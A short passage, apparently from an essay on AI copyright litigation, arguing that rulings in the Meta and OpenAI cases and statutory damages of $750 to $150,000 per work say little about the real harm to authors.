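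The outcome of a case doesn't show the size of the harm either. Meta won because thirteen authors brought the wrong evidence, and Stein could rule for OpenAI on the legal meaning of "market" even if the plaintiffs proved large losses. He could also rule against OpenAI because of lost licence fees, without making any finding on dilution. Damages would be a poor measure of harm too, because owners of registered copyrights can usually choose a fixed sum for each infringed work, from $750 up to $150,000 for deliberate infringement, without proving any lost sales.
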